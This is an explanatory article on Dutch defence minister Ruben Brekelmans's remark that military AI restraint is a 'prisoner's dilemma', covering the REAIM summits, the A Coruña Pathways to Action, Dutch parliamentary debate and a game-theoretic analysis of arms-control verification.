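# Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans on the prisoner's dilemma of military AI restraint

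## What Brekelmans said, and the summit where he said it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supplies, suggest targets and guide weapons. Since 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea have led an attempt to agree on international rules for it at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters there that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma": they want responsible limits on military AI, but they do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted. The same day, the United States, China and most of the other states present declined to sign the summit's closing document.

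### The remarks and the speaker

In a short Reuters story, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) first gave Brekelmans's view in a single sentence: governments want to put responsible restrictions in place but do not want to limit themselves relative to adversaries. Only the words "prisoner's dilemma" are in quotation marks in that sentence, and the rest is Waldersee's summary.

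"Russia and China are moving very fast," Brekelmans said. He concluded that this makes progress in developing AI urgent, and that it makes work on using AI responsibly more urgent too. He described the two tasks as going "hand-in-hand". Waldersee did not record Brekelmans's reasons for the second, less obvious conclusion.

Only the quoted part names the adversaries, and the dilemma itself is explained only in the summary. Brekelmans may have used the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" loosely, as people often do, rather than in its exact game theory sense.

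Brekelmans, born in 1986, studied economics at Tilburg, global politics at the London School of Economics and public administration at Harvard. He worked as a strategy consultant and then a civil servant before he entered parliament in 2021 for the VVD, a centre-right liberal party, and became its spokesman on foreign policy. He argued for sending weapons to Ukraine before the Russian invasion of 2022. He became defence minister in Dick Schoof's cabinet on 2 July 2024. Two months later, he and his state secretary announced an extra €2.4 billion a year for the armed forces.

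By the time of the summit, that cabinet was only a caretaker, and Brekelmans had 18 days left in the post. Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius became minister on 23 February 2026 as part of the new Jetten government, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Minister of Defence* page. Brekelmans took over from her as the VVD's leader in parliament, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. She was still minister on 24 November 2026 (The Hague Insider, *Defence Minister Yeşilgöz*, 2026), and he was still parliamentary leader on 28 November (Nieuws.nl, *Brekelmans wil 'verdeeldheid in VVD niet aanwakkeren'*, 2026).

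### What a prisoner's dilemma is

The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the usual story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does. Both therefore testify and spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

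Now put two rival states in place of the suspects, and limits on military AI in place of silence. (A limit, here, is any rule a state accepts on how it develops or uses military AI, binding or not.) Each state ranks four outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst:

| | The rival keeps to limits | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This state keeps to limits** | 3 | 1 |
| **This state does not** | 4 | 2 |

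A state gains by dropping its limits whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps to limits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival does not. Both states reason this way, so both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had kept to limits.

Waldersee's summary describes only part of this. In it, a government wants limits but fears being the only one to keep them, which corresponds to the gap between 3 and 1. For a true prisoner's dilemma, the government must also prefer to break the limits when it is certain that its rival will keep them, and the rival must rank the outcomes in the same order.

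### Military AI, autonomous weapons and human control

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, and most of it is not a weapon. The opening of the Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) produced in Seoul, lists command and control, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, training, information management and logistics. Brekelmans spoke of "developing AI" without specifying a use, so his remark covers all of these.

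Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. States dispute the exact definition, and a UN group of governmental experts has been working on one for years. Its current wording, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts accept this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part of their draft has consensus until all of it does.

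A decision support system is software that stops one step earlier, analysing data and suggesting targets or actions to a human, who decides. The distinction is less clear in practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that these systems directly, and often significantly, influence the people who make the decisions.

Human control is the requirement that people make decisions to use force and can answer for them. According to the Red Cross (ICRC) document *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain*, the legal reason is that humans, not machines, remain responsible under the law for those decisions. It is unsettled how much control this requires. The UN experts' draft includes the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which ThePrint quoted from a Reuters report in March 2026, and an army could interpret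 "context appropriate" broadly.

### Three summits, three documents

The first REAIM summit grew out of a more ambitious proposal. In 2021 the Dutch parliament passed a motion calling on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, and this led to the summit, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). UN experts had been meeting on such weapons since 2016, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block them. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to broaden the conversation to all military AI, not just lethal autonomous weapons, according to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean research school.

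The first summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Government of the Netherlands counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. States met separately on the second day, and the outcome was a Call to Action. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published by Just Security the following month, called it "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures". The summit also led to a Global Commission of experts, which published its recommendations in September 2025.

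The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), issued three years before Brekelmans spoke, warns in paragraph 8 that a state that adopts AI too late may be at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause unintended harm. Seoul's Blueprint for Action, from September 2024, similarly states in paragraph 12 that work on responsible AI can proceed alongside research and development without hampering them. Brekelmans' "hand-in-hand" was thus close to agreed REAIM language, versions of which states had been endorsing since before he became minister.

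The A Coruña summit was planned for the second half of 2025 but slipped to February 2026. More than 1,000 people from about 85 delegations attended, according to *Inteligencia artificial al servicio de la paz* (2026) in Revista Española de Defensa, the Spanish defence ministry's magazine. The summit's outcome document is the Pathways to Action.

### What the Pathways to Action contains

The text that REAIM adopted in A Coruña has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven are introductory. The other 21 are recommendations, and the signatories "invite" everyone concerned to follow them, companies and universities included. (Waldersee counted "20 principles". Twenty is the number of paragraphs in the 2024 Blueprint; it is also what remains of the 21 if one leaves out the last, which concerns future REAIM hosts. She did not explain the figure.)

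Paragraphs 8 to 12 cover general practice. States should comply with international law, plan for responsible use from the earliest design stage, and keep legal and ethical responsibility with states and individuals, not with machines or algorithms. Paragraph 11 covers reliability, bias, tampering, and the possibility that AI capabilities, up to and including artificial superintelligence, advance faster than the methods for testing them. Under paragraph 12, decision support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. The right degree of human involvement depends, among other things, on the operational context, the function, the technology, and the training and fatigue of its users.

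The next nine paragraphs, 13 to 21, concern what a state does at home, and they are the most practical part. A state should:

- train operators and commanders before a system enters use;
- consider risk assessments before deployment, and update them as conditions change;
- test systems, and where appropriate certify them, for defined uses;
- review AI-enabled weapons for their legality;
- protect data against theft and poisoning;
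- keep audit trails and report incidents;
- write accountability into doctrine and, where relevant, rules of engagement;
- draw clear chains of command;
- name a responsible official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer.

Only three paragraphs deal with relations between states. Paragraph 23 is the one that matters for the problem Brekelmans described. It covers confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of one state misreading another. It lists four kinds: sharing national policies and methods of legal review, holding joint seminars and table-top exercises, visiting each other's facilities, and setting up crisis communications. Policies and methods are to be shared "where consistent with national security", and a similar condition applies to the visits. The last four paragraphs are about industry, academia and civil society.

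None of this is legally binding. The text bans no type of weapon, sets no timetable and includes no way for one state to verify that another keeps to an agreed limit. Paragraph 15 does mention verification, but in the sense of checking that a system works as intended. The text refers to human judgement and human involvement, but never uses the phrase "human control".

The 2026 text, the Pathways to Action, is weaker than its predecessor on nuclear weapons, which it does not mention. Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint covers maintaining human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Global Commission had wanted a legally binding agreement on such control. This was one of its five core recommendations, of which the states took up only two, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The states also passed over a permanent forum for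 dialogue and a central network of experts.

### Who signed

| Summit | Document | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 80 | 57 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | no | no |

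The figures for The Hague come from Just Security, and the 80 refers to states at the governmental roundtable. Other counts of the endorsements differ slightly, with more than 50 in RSIS and more than 60 in Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. For Seoul, the 61 is the host government's count, published in the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Seoul attendance figure comes from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*.

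First-day support was 41 per cent of those attending in A Coruña, against roughly 71 per cent in The Hague and 64 per cent in Seoul. The comparison is rough because the organisers did not always count attendance the same way and states can sign after a summit closes, as several did after A Coruña. RSIS counted 40 endorsements on 26 February 2026, and an undated list on the Spanish foreign ministry's website, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, which is still the lowest total of the three summits.

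Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing the new text's more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Several delegates also mentioned strained relations between the United States and its European allies.

The 45 include most of western Europe, along with Canada, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine. Austria, which stayed out in 2023, also signed. Finland and Norway signed, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not. All six border Russia, so Brekelmans' dilemma, applied to countries on Russia's border, does not alone explain the four absences.

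The Reuters story is misleading about China's record. Waldersee conflated the first two summits and wrote that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a blueprint. That describes Seoul correctly, but China had endorsed the Call to Action at The Hague in 2023, as Lee noted in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* when it declined to endorse the Seoul text a year later. So one of the two rivals Brekelmans named has endorsed a REAIM text, though only the vaguest of them. The hosts did not invite Russia, the other rival, to The Hague, and it is not on the Spanish list.

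## Setting out his argument in full

Brekelmans gave Reuters his conclusions but almost none of his reasoning. Most of it can be pieced together from his earlier statements in Seoul in 2024, in a letter to parliament in December 2025 and in a committee debate on 28 January 2026, a week before the A Coruña summit. His speech at the summit also describes the dangers he had in mind.

### Seoul, and the letter to parliament

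Brekelmans had been minister for two months when he attended the Seoul summit. Some 30 of the governments there did not back the Blueprint for Action, and he responded that states would "never have the whole world on board", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). He said that how to deal with noncompliance was "a complicated dilemma that we should also put on the table", 17 months before he called it a prisoner's dilemma. On X he added that there were no agreed principles yet, and that he wanted them in order to use AI responsibly and "to confront countries that break rules".

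These remarks blur the distinction between refusing to sign a text and breaking it. States that stayed out prompted the question from Seoul, but the post on X is about states that break rules.

The letter of 15 December 2025 is the fullest written account of the policy. Brekelmans signed it with the foreign minister, David van Weel, in reply to a motion asking the government to keep leading the international dialogue on military AI and, if possible, to arrive at international norms. In the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), the two ministers wrote that great powers such as the United States and China are investing heavily in military AI and that the Netherlands must not fall behind, so the defence ministry would invest too. They added that the country needed a position on the spread of the technology, human judgement and compliance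 with the laws of war.

They acknowledged that diverging geopolitical interests limit the prospects for international norms, and that regulation is hard because the same AI has civilian and military uses and new applications appear quickly. They thought it important that the states which develop or use autonomous weapons take part in any further UN talks on them. They also wrote in the letter that coordinating the REAIM process gives the Netherlands more diplomatic and strategic influence, a benefit Brekelmans did not mention to Reuters. A small country can gain that influence even if the rules have little effect.

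### The debate of 28 January

The committee had met mainly to discuss cyber security, and Brekelmans reached AI only at the end of his answers. But he explained more of his reasoning in the lower house's official record of the debate, *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), than anywhere else.

The challenge came from Erkens, a member of Brekelmans's own party, the VVD. He called the focus on human control praiseworthy but warned against naivety. Both Russia and Ukraine, he said, already used AI to guide drones through the last stretch of an attack, and the German defence company Helsing was warning that swarms able to decide faster than any human might be only months away. He asked whether the government was needlessly restricting Dutch companies when Russia would certainly not let such concerns slow it down, and whether the Netherlands could risk falling behind.

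Brekelmans first disputed that there was much restriction to complain of. No international rules deal specifically with military AI, he said, and the Netherlands does not hold its companies back with specific legislation any more than its adversaries do. (Van Duijvenvoorde, of the right-wing party FVD, had asked about a different burden, the European Union's general AI Act, which he thought was slowing down the private companies that the armed forces depend on. Brekelmans did not take that up.)

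Brekelmans saw the absence of specific rules on military AI as the reason to seek some. The laws of war contain general provisions that also apply to AI, but states have never agreed on what they find acceptable, so they have nothing specific to hold one another to. He conceded that adversaries will "undoubtedly" not keep to such agreements, but said that other states could then at least confront them with what was agreed, and possibly impose sanctions.

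He strongly agreed with Erkens that the Netherlands should not accept rules that restrict it too much relative to its adversaries. In the international talks he saw countries at one extreme that find AI frightening and want to restrict themselves heavily, and countries at the other that would allow everything. The Netherlands took a position in between. It wanted common frameworks for confronting others, but not ones that would restrict it so much that it fell behind.

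Van Lanschot, of the Christian Democratic CDA, asked whether Brekelmans was arguing for a Geneva-style convention on AI. Brekelmans said it would be very nice to reach further agreements, but that it remained to be seen whether the talks could ever lead to a legal framework. Belhirch, the D66 member who chaired the meeting, pointed out that technology was moving very fast and legislation slowly, and asked about diplomatic pressure and a timetable.

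In reply, Brekelmans warned that countries drop out if the process moves too fast. He also said that a group of progressive countries can very easily put something on paper that the players who really matter will ignore. He argued that a text needs enough support and realism to be of serious use in confronting others. But he agreed with Belhirch that the speed of developments was reason enough to keep up the pressure.

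That last point gives a reason missing from the Reuters story. If the technology advances quickly and rules take years, each year of delay leaves more systems in use without agreed rules. A rival's speed could then make both AI development and work on responsible use more urgent.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Brekelmans (2026) began his summit speech, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, with the military benefits of AI. He cited Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of 1 June 2025 in which, by his account, 117 drones trained to recognise strategic bombers struck Russia's bomber fleet. He then warned that AI can pick the wrong target, multiply errors, blur responsibility and escalate a conflict beyond human control. He said it was unacceptable to entrust machines with life-or-death decisions "without proper human agency and control". He also asked for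 practical regulation and for ambition "grounded in reality".

Brekelmans never set the whole argument out in order. Put together from these occasions, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Military AI brings real advantages, and the Netherlands must not fall behind its adversaries in it.
2. Military AI also brings serious dangers, and leaving life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control is unacceptable.
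3. No international rules deal specifically with military AI, so states have little to hold one another to.
4. Adversaries will break whatever rules states agree on.
5. Rules are still worth having, because other states can confront those who break them and perhaps impose sanctions.
6. Rules are useful in this way only if they have broad support and the states that matter take them seriously. Moving too fast loses countries.
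7. Russia and China are moving very fast.

Brekelmans concludes that the Netherlands should urgently develop military AI and, just as urgently, work towards common rules on its use, as long as those rules do not leave the country behind its adversaries.

### Which limits are left

The proviso at the end of that conclusion rules out more than it seems to, because it implies that the Netherlands should accept only limits it could safely keep even if Russia broke them. Brekelmans expects Russia to do so, and the Dutch would then lose whatever advantage the forbidden use would have given them and get no Russian restraint in return.

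Brekelmans objected to rules that restrict the Dutch "too much", but he did not say that a limit must involve no disadvantage at all. Gijs Tuinman, his state secretary, told the same committee that the armed forces do not need the very best technology, only technology 10 to 15 per cent better than their opponents'. A country with that lead could accept a limit that reduced it slightly and still be ahead. But Tuinman did not draw this conclusion, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure a lead in military AI so finely. Two opponents also cannot both have such a lead over each other.

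Many limits would pass this test easily. An army that tests its software, trains its operators, protects its data from tampering and keeps its chain of command clear will usually fight better. Most of the domestic measures recommended in the Pathways to Action are of this kind. Crisis hotlines and shared policies also involve little sacrifice. The difficult cases are limits that forbid something militarily useful, such as a ban on letting a drone choose human targets by itself after jamming cuts it off from its operator.

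Brekelmans's positions in the speech and the debate would conflict if Russia gained a decisive advantage by removing human control. In A Coruña, he called machine decisions over life and death without proper human control unacceptable, and he attached no condition about what rivals do. In the debate a week earlier, he had rejected rules that would leave the Netherlands behind. He would have to give up one of these positions, though he could try to keep both by interpreting "proper" broadly, so that a commander who sets the area, the time and the type of target counts as being in control. That would reduce the disadvantage to the Netherlands, but the rule would also forbid less.

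Brekelmans's argument can also be read more sympathetically. States break the laws of war too, yet hardly anyone concludes that those laws are useless, since they give courts and other governments a standard for judging violations. Brekelmans may have been asking for rules that are worth having even when some states break them. He said "undoubtedly" in a live debate, to a sceptical member of his own party, and probably did not mean that no agreement could ever influence Russia or China. If an agreement restrained them even partly, the Dutch would get something in return for their own restraint and could accept more limits.

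On that reading, his argument is consistent but does not solve the problem he described to Reuters. The dilemma concerns limits that a state wants but dares not keep alone. The limits that pass his test are mostly ones that a sensible army would keep anyway. An agreement on them could still be useful by spreading good practice and making accidents rarer.

The argument relies on the prospect of confronting violators to fill the gap, and this is its weakest part. To confront a state over a breach, others must be able to show that the breach happened, and their case is much stronger if the state had accepted the rule. Russia has endorsed none of the three REAIM texts, and China only the first. Sanctions are also a doubtful deterrent against Russia, which has continued its war in Ukraine despite facing many.

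The problem of pace that Brekelmans warned about makes this harder. A rule has to be fairly precise before anyone can prove a breach, but precise rules discourage states from joining. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research had made a similar point in Seoul. DW reported that he saw a very high risk that going "too fast, too soon" would keep many countries away. The low number of endorsements in A Coruña is consistent with the warning, though transatlantic tension also made some states hesitant to sign.

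### Whether a rival's speed makes both tasks more urgent

Brekelmans says that developing AI and using it responsibly go "hand-in-hand", which suggests that they help each other, or at least do not get in each other's way. This goes further than saying that both are becoming more urgent, because two urgent tasks can still compete for the same people, money and time.

Sometimes they do help each other. A targeting system that mistakes an ambulance for an army truck is unlawful to rely on and ineffective, and the same tests would expose both faults. The first of Brekelmans's three points in A Coruña was that soldiers, developers and other states must all be able to trust military AI, which requires it to be lawful, predictable and understandable. Soldiers may well not use a system they do not trust. Experience with the technology also helps in writing rules for it. The Ministerie van Defensie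 letter describes the Netherlands using its expertise in responsible military AI to help prepare the summit, and says that the ministry will keep investing in that expertise.

But the two can conflict, as Tuinman's half of the January debate shows. He said a drone or a piece of software is practically out of date after three weeks and needs an update. He wanted technology to reach the operational environment as fast as possible, so that the armed forces could learn from using it. If a thorough test takes two months and a new version is due every three weeks, the ministry must either cut back the testing or delay the updates. Tuinman also described telling procurement staff to finish a market survey in one week instead of the 22 months they would otherwise have had. A market survey is not a safety test, but a ministry in that much of a hurry will be tempted to shorten its safety tests too.

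Human control can conflict with speed more directly. Tuinman told the Tweede Kamer committee that in defence against drones, 90 per cent of what makes a system work is software and autonomy, because people no longer have time to select the right target and work out the path to it. Shooting down a drone does not in itself kill anyone, so this example does not cross the line that Brekelmans drew in his speech. But time could be just as short when the target is a vehicle with people in it, and requiring a person to approve each shot would then reduce the speed that the technology was meant to provide.

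"Hand-in-hand" is a fair description of reliability, but it doesn't fit human approval in a fight where seconds count. The Dutch ministry's budgets and test schedules would show how far it lets one task crowd out the other. The December letter lists research into human control, liability and international law, but gives no sums for it. Tuinman mentioned €1.2 billion for the strategy on industry and innovation, but that strategy covers far more than AI, so these figures do not allow a comparison.

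### Which countries he was worried about

The December letter names the United States and China as the big investors in military AI and does not mention Russia. In A Coruña, Brekelmans told Waldersee that Russia and China were moving very fast, without mentioning the United States.

The letter and the remark differ partly because the letter is about who is spending and the remark is about adversaries. But the difference affects what "falling behind" means in the argument. Falling behind Russia could mean losing a war. Falling behind the United States, an ally, would mean depending on American suppliers and having less say in how the technology develops. That is a reason to invest, but hardly a reason to fear limits.

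The Netherlands would most likely fight Russia as part of NATO, so a limit that only the Dutch kept might make little difference to the balance between NATO and Russia. That depends on the allies joining the fight. Rob de Wijk, of the research institute HCSS (2026), wrote in July that European armed forces could no longer take American support for granted. If they can rely on it less, their own limits would matter more.

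Erkens had instead grouped the United States with China, asking in a question about cyber operations whether "countries like China and the US" would keep more freedom of action than the Netherlands. The United States did not sign the Pathways to Action either. Brekelmans's contrast between responsible governments and unrestricted adversaries therefore leaves out the United States, an ally and major military power that did not want these limits.

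### What the next government kept

The Jetten government largely continued the policy. In its defence policy letter of 24 April 2026, published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government says that Russian aggression and an increasingly assertive China together pose the greatest challenges to Dutch security since the end of the Cold War. The letter also lists AI among the technologies that increasingly decide conflicts.

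Also in April, two D66 members asked the new minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, whether the Netherlands should set its own standards for military AI rather than leave them to outside powers. She answered on 19 May, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), that international law already applies in full and that the Netherlands supports NATO's principles for responsible use. She added that for new agreements to be effective, it is important that the states developing the most advanced AI take part. This is close to Brekelmans's point about the players who really matter, though she did not repeat his prediction that adversaries would cheat.

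The defence white paper, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Defensienota 2026* (2026), followed on 29 June. In its cover letter, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and her state secretary, Derk Boswijk, described rapid innovation and unmanned systems as an important feature of the future armed forces, with people remaining the core of their fighting power. The ministry expects unmanned systems to account for more than half of operational capabilities within five years, and wants to raise innovation gradually to ten per cent of the defence budget, according to World Ports' *Dutch Defence Strategy prioritises unmanned systems*. Boswijk called for armed forces that take risks and learn "whilst fighting". A person may still be steering an unmanned drone from a distance. De Wijk complained that the white paper gave only a broad direction and left unclear how the ministry would carry it out.

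On the same day, Boswijk sent parliament a letter about a decision that shows this reluctance to give up an advantage. In the letter, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (2026), he wrote that decision support systems provide a decisive lead over opponents and are an "operational necessity". The American company Palantir dominates the market for these systems, and the government wants to stop depending on it. But the government will keep using Palantir's software until a European replacement works, which it expects in mid-2028. Until then, only screened Palantir employees with Dutch nationality may access the network, the data stay in the Netherlands, and Palantir staff take no part in operations. These safeguards address sovereignty rather than how soldiers use the software's advice, though parliament had asked about dependence on Palantir.

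Boswijk returned to the wider subject in August, in a speech at the Vatican that Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's website, published. He repeated several of Brekelmans's sentences from A Coruña word for word, including the one calling it unacceptable for machines to make life-or-death decisions without proper human control. He also kept the pairing of development and responsibility, saying that ethics without innovation becomes irrelevant and innovation without ethics becomes dangerous. He described advanced AI as concentrated in the United States and China, as the December letter had. He announced that the Netherlands would co-host another REAIM summit in Kenya in 2027, which RSIS had thought uncertain in February.

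Boswijk went somewhat further than Brekelmans on human control. In January, Brekelmans had said that states should work out together when to keep a "human in the loop", while Van Lanschot insisted that there must be one. Boswijk, who belongs to Van Lanschot's party, said the Dutch government's position was that humans have to stay in the loop.

Boswijk also gave a reason for limits that Brekelmans had not used on these occasions. He wanted a clear legal framework so that a soldier who defends the country in an innovative way would not be reprimanded afterwards because the rules were unclear. Dutch soldiers would benefit from that clarity even if Russia ignored the rules.

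## Testing whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma

Whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how each side ranks the four possible outcomes, and Brekelmans described only part of that ranking. If states chose only once, the ranking alone would determine what they should do. But Russia and the Netherlands will be making such choices for decades, so the sizes of the gains and losses matter too. The payoffs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for military AI.

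### Why each side races

Suppose a state gets 5 if it races while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Game theorists call these payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker's payoff). State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

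The reasoning is the same as with the ranks from 4 to 1. A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side still does better by breaking it.

Racing does two different things for A. Against a rival that holds back, it brings an advantage worth 2. Against a rival that races, it prevents a loss of 1. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, called these offensive and defensive incentives, and a prisoner's dilemma has both. (The security dilemma of his title is the problem that a state's efforts to protect itself often make other states less safe.)

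Brekelmans mentioned only the defensive incentive. Nothing in Waldersee's summary suggests that governments would exploit an adversary that had limited itself. Two weeks after the summit, Capri (2026) used the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" in much the same way in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* He wrote that the United States and China face this dilemma in military AI because each accelerates "to avoid falling victim to the other". Tsagas also adopted Brekelmans's description in a May 2026 article.

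Testing whether the Dutch government has the offensive incentive too means asking whether it would build a particular weapon even if inspectors proved beyond doubt that Russia had given that weapon up. If it would, it ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. If it wouldn't, the problem is one of trust, which is easier to solve.

### The same numbers in a different order

Rearranging the four payoffs gives three other games. The rankings follow *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), in which the political scientist Kenneth Oye compared these games as models of how states deal with one another.

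| Game | Race alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In an assurance game, each side likes joint restraint best. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave to chase a rabbit. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better by leaving too. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone holds back and one in which everyone races.

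Let p be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is the better choice once p is above one third. But if holding back alone means defeat, so that S is −9 instead of 0, the state needs to be more than 83 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Similarly, a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today chases the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and he expected a world of small states to suffer from it more than a world of large ones.

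A government in an assurance game should show that it is willing to hold back, make its restraint easy to check and ask for the same in return. It should also limit what it would lose if the other side did not hold back. Brekelmans's position on machines that decide over life and death looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. If he meant it, the Dutch would not want such a weapon even if Russia held back and the weapon would give them an advantage.

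Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In this game mutual racing is the worst outcome, perhaps because two automated forces could start a war that neither government wanted. A state that is sure its rival will race does better by holding back, which scores 1 instead of 0. This gives both sides a reason to look stubborn, and Jervis lists pretending not to understand the situation as one tactic. A government should avoid public commitments to race that it could not withdraw, and open a channel for backing down together. Chicken is a poor model of a long arms race, though. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) set it aside in *Arms Races and Cooperation* because it is highly unstable, whereas in an arms race both sides keep racing year after year.

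In deadlock, at least one side prefers an open race to limits on both. No agreement on such limits can benefit both sides, so a government should spend its diplomatic effort elsewhere and attend to its defences. It could also try to change the rival's preferences, but that is slow. Oye cites a warning from Harrison Wagner, another political scientist, that observers of a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the two sides failed to act on a common interest.

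That warning applies to Brekelmans's remark that Russia and China are moving very fast. Rivals race in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, and in an assurance game without trust, so speed alone cannot show which game they are playing. Telling these games apart requires evidence of what each power says, signs and refuses.

The two sides may also rank the outcomes differently, which is why Downs and colleagues analysed each state's preferences separately. Suppose the Dutch have the assurance ranking and Russia has the prisoner's dilemma ranking. Russia races whatever the Dutch do, the Dutch race in reply, and both get 1, just as they would if each wanted to exploit the other. But here, getting Russia to hold back would be enough, because the Dutch would then hold back without being forced.

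It is easy to leave out mutual restraint, the outcome on which all this depends. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, and both build. He favoured the railway because, if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but that was better than letting Russia build alone. He never considered the case in which neither built. In the January debate, Erkens similarly asked only about Dutch restraint against an unrestrained Russia, because he thought Russian restraint was out of the question. That amounts to saying that the game is deadlock, or that no agreement could be enforced, and either claim needs evidence.

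### What repetition changes

Game theorists have long known that cooperation is more feasible in a prisoner's dilemma when the players meet again. According to the political scientist Fearon, writers on the US-Soviet arms race commonly modelled it as a prisoner's dilemma, and could represent arms control as a stable outcome by repeating the game. Oye credits Robert Axelrod with the main argument, which is that if each side reciprocates the other's restraint or racing, a state's current choice affects what it can expect later.

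Suppose two states with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs have agreed to hold back. If either catches the other cheating, both race from then on. Let q be the chance that a breach is detected in any one round, and let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one.

1. A state that cheats once gains T − R in that round.
2. If its rival finds out, it gets P instead of R in every later round. The total loss, valued today, is d(R − P) / (1 − d).
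3. It finds cheating unattractive if q times that loss is at least as large as the gain.

Rearranged, restraint holds when

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

With the numbers above, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − d) / d. The same threshold applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until it is caught.

| Weight on the next round (d) | Chance of detection needed per round (q) |
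|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| below 0.5 | no chance of detection is enough |

Verification therefore does not have to be perfect. If both sides care about the future, a one-in-four chance of discovery each round can be enough to deter them from cheating. Critics of arms control are right that some cheating would go unnoticed, but this alone does not show that an agreement would fail.

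The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If the forbidden system were so useful that T rose from 5 to 9, the required chance of detection at d = 0.8 would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. If joint restraint were worth 4 instead of 3, with T still at 5, the required chance would fall to about 0.08. A minister who wants an agreement to last can try to change any of these values, for instance by making the forbidden system less useful against Dutch forces.

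If inspections also raise false alarms that end the agreement in 5 per cent of rounds in which nobody has cheated, the required chance of detection at d = 0.8 rises from 0.25 to 0.35, because an agreement that is more likely to collapse anyway is less worth keeping. Oye points out that states may not agree on what a breach is. The United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different ideas of what would violate their terms of détente, the easing of tension between them in the 1970s. The UN experts' phrase "context appropriate" could cause the same kind of disagreement.

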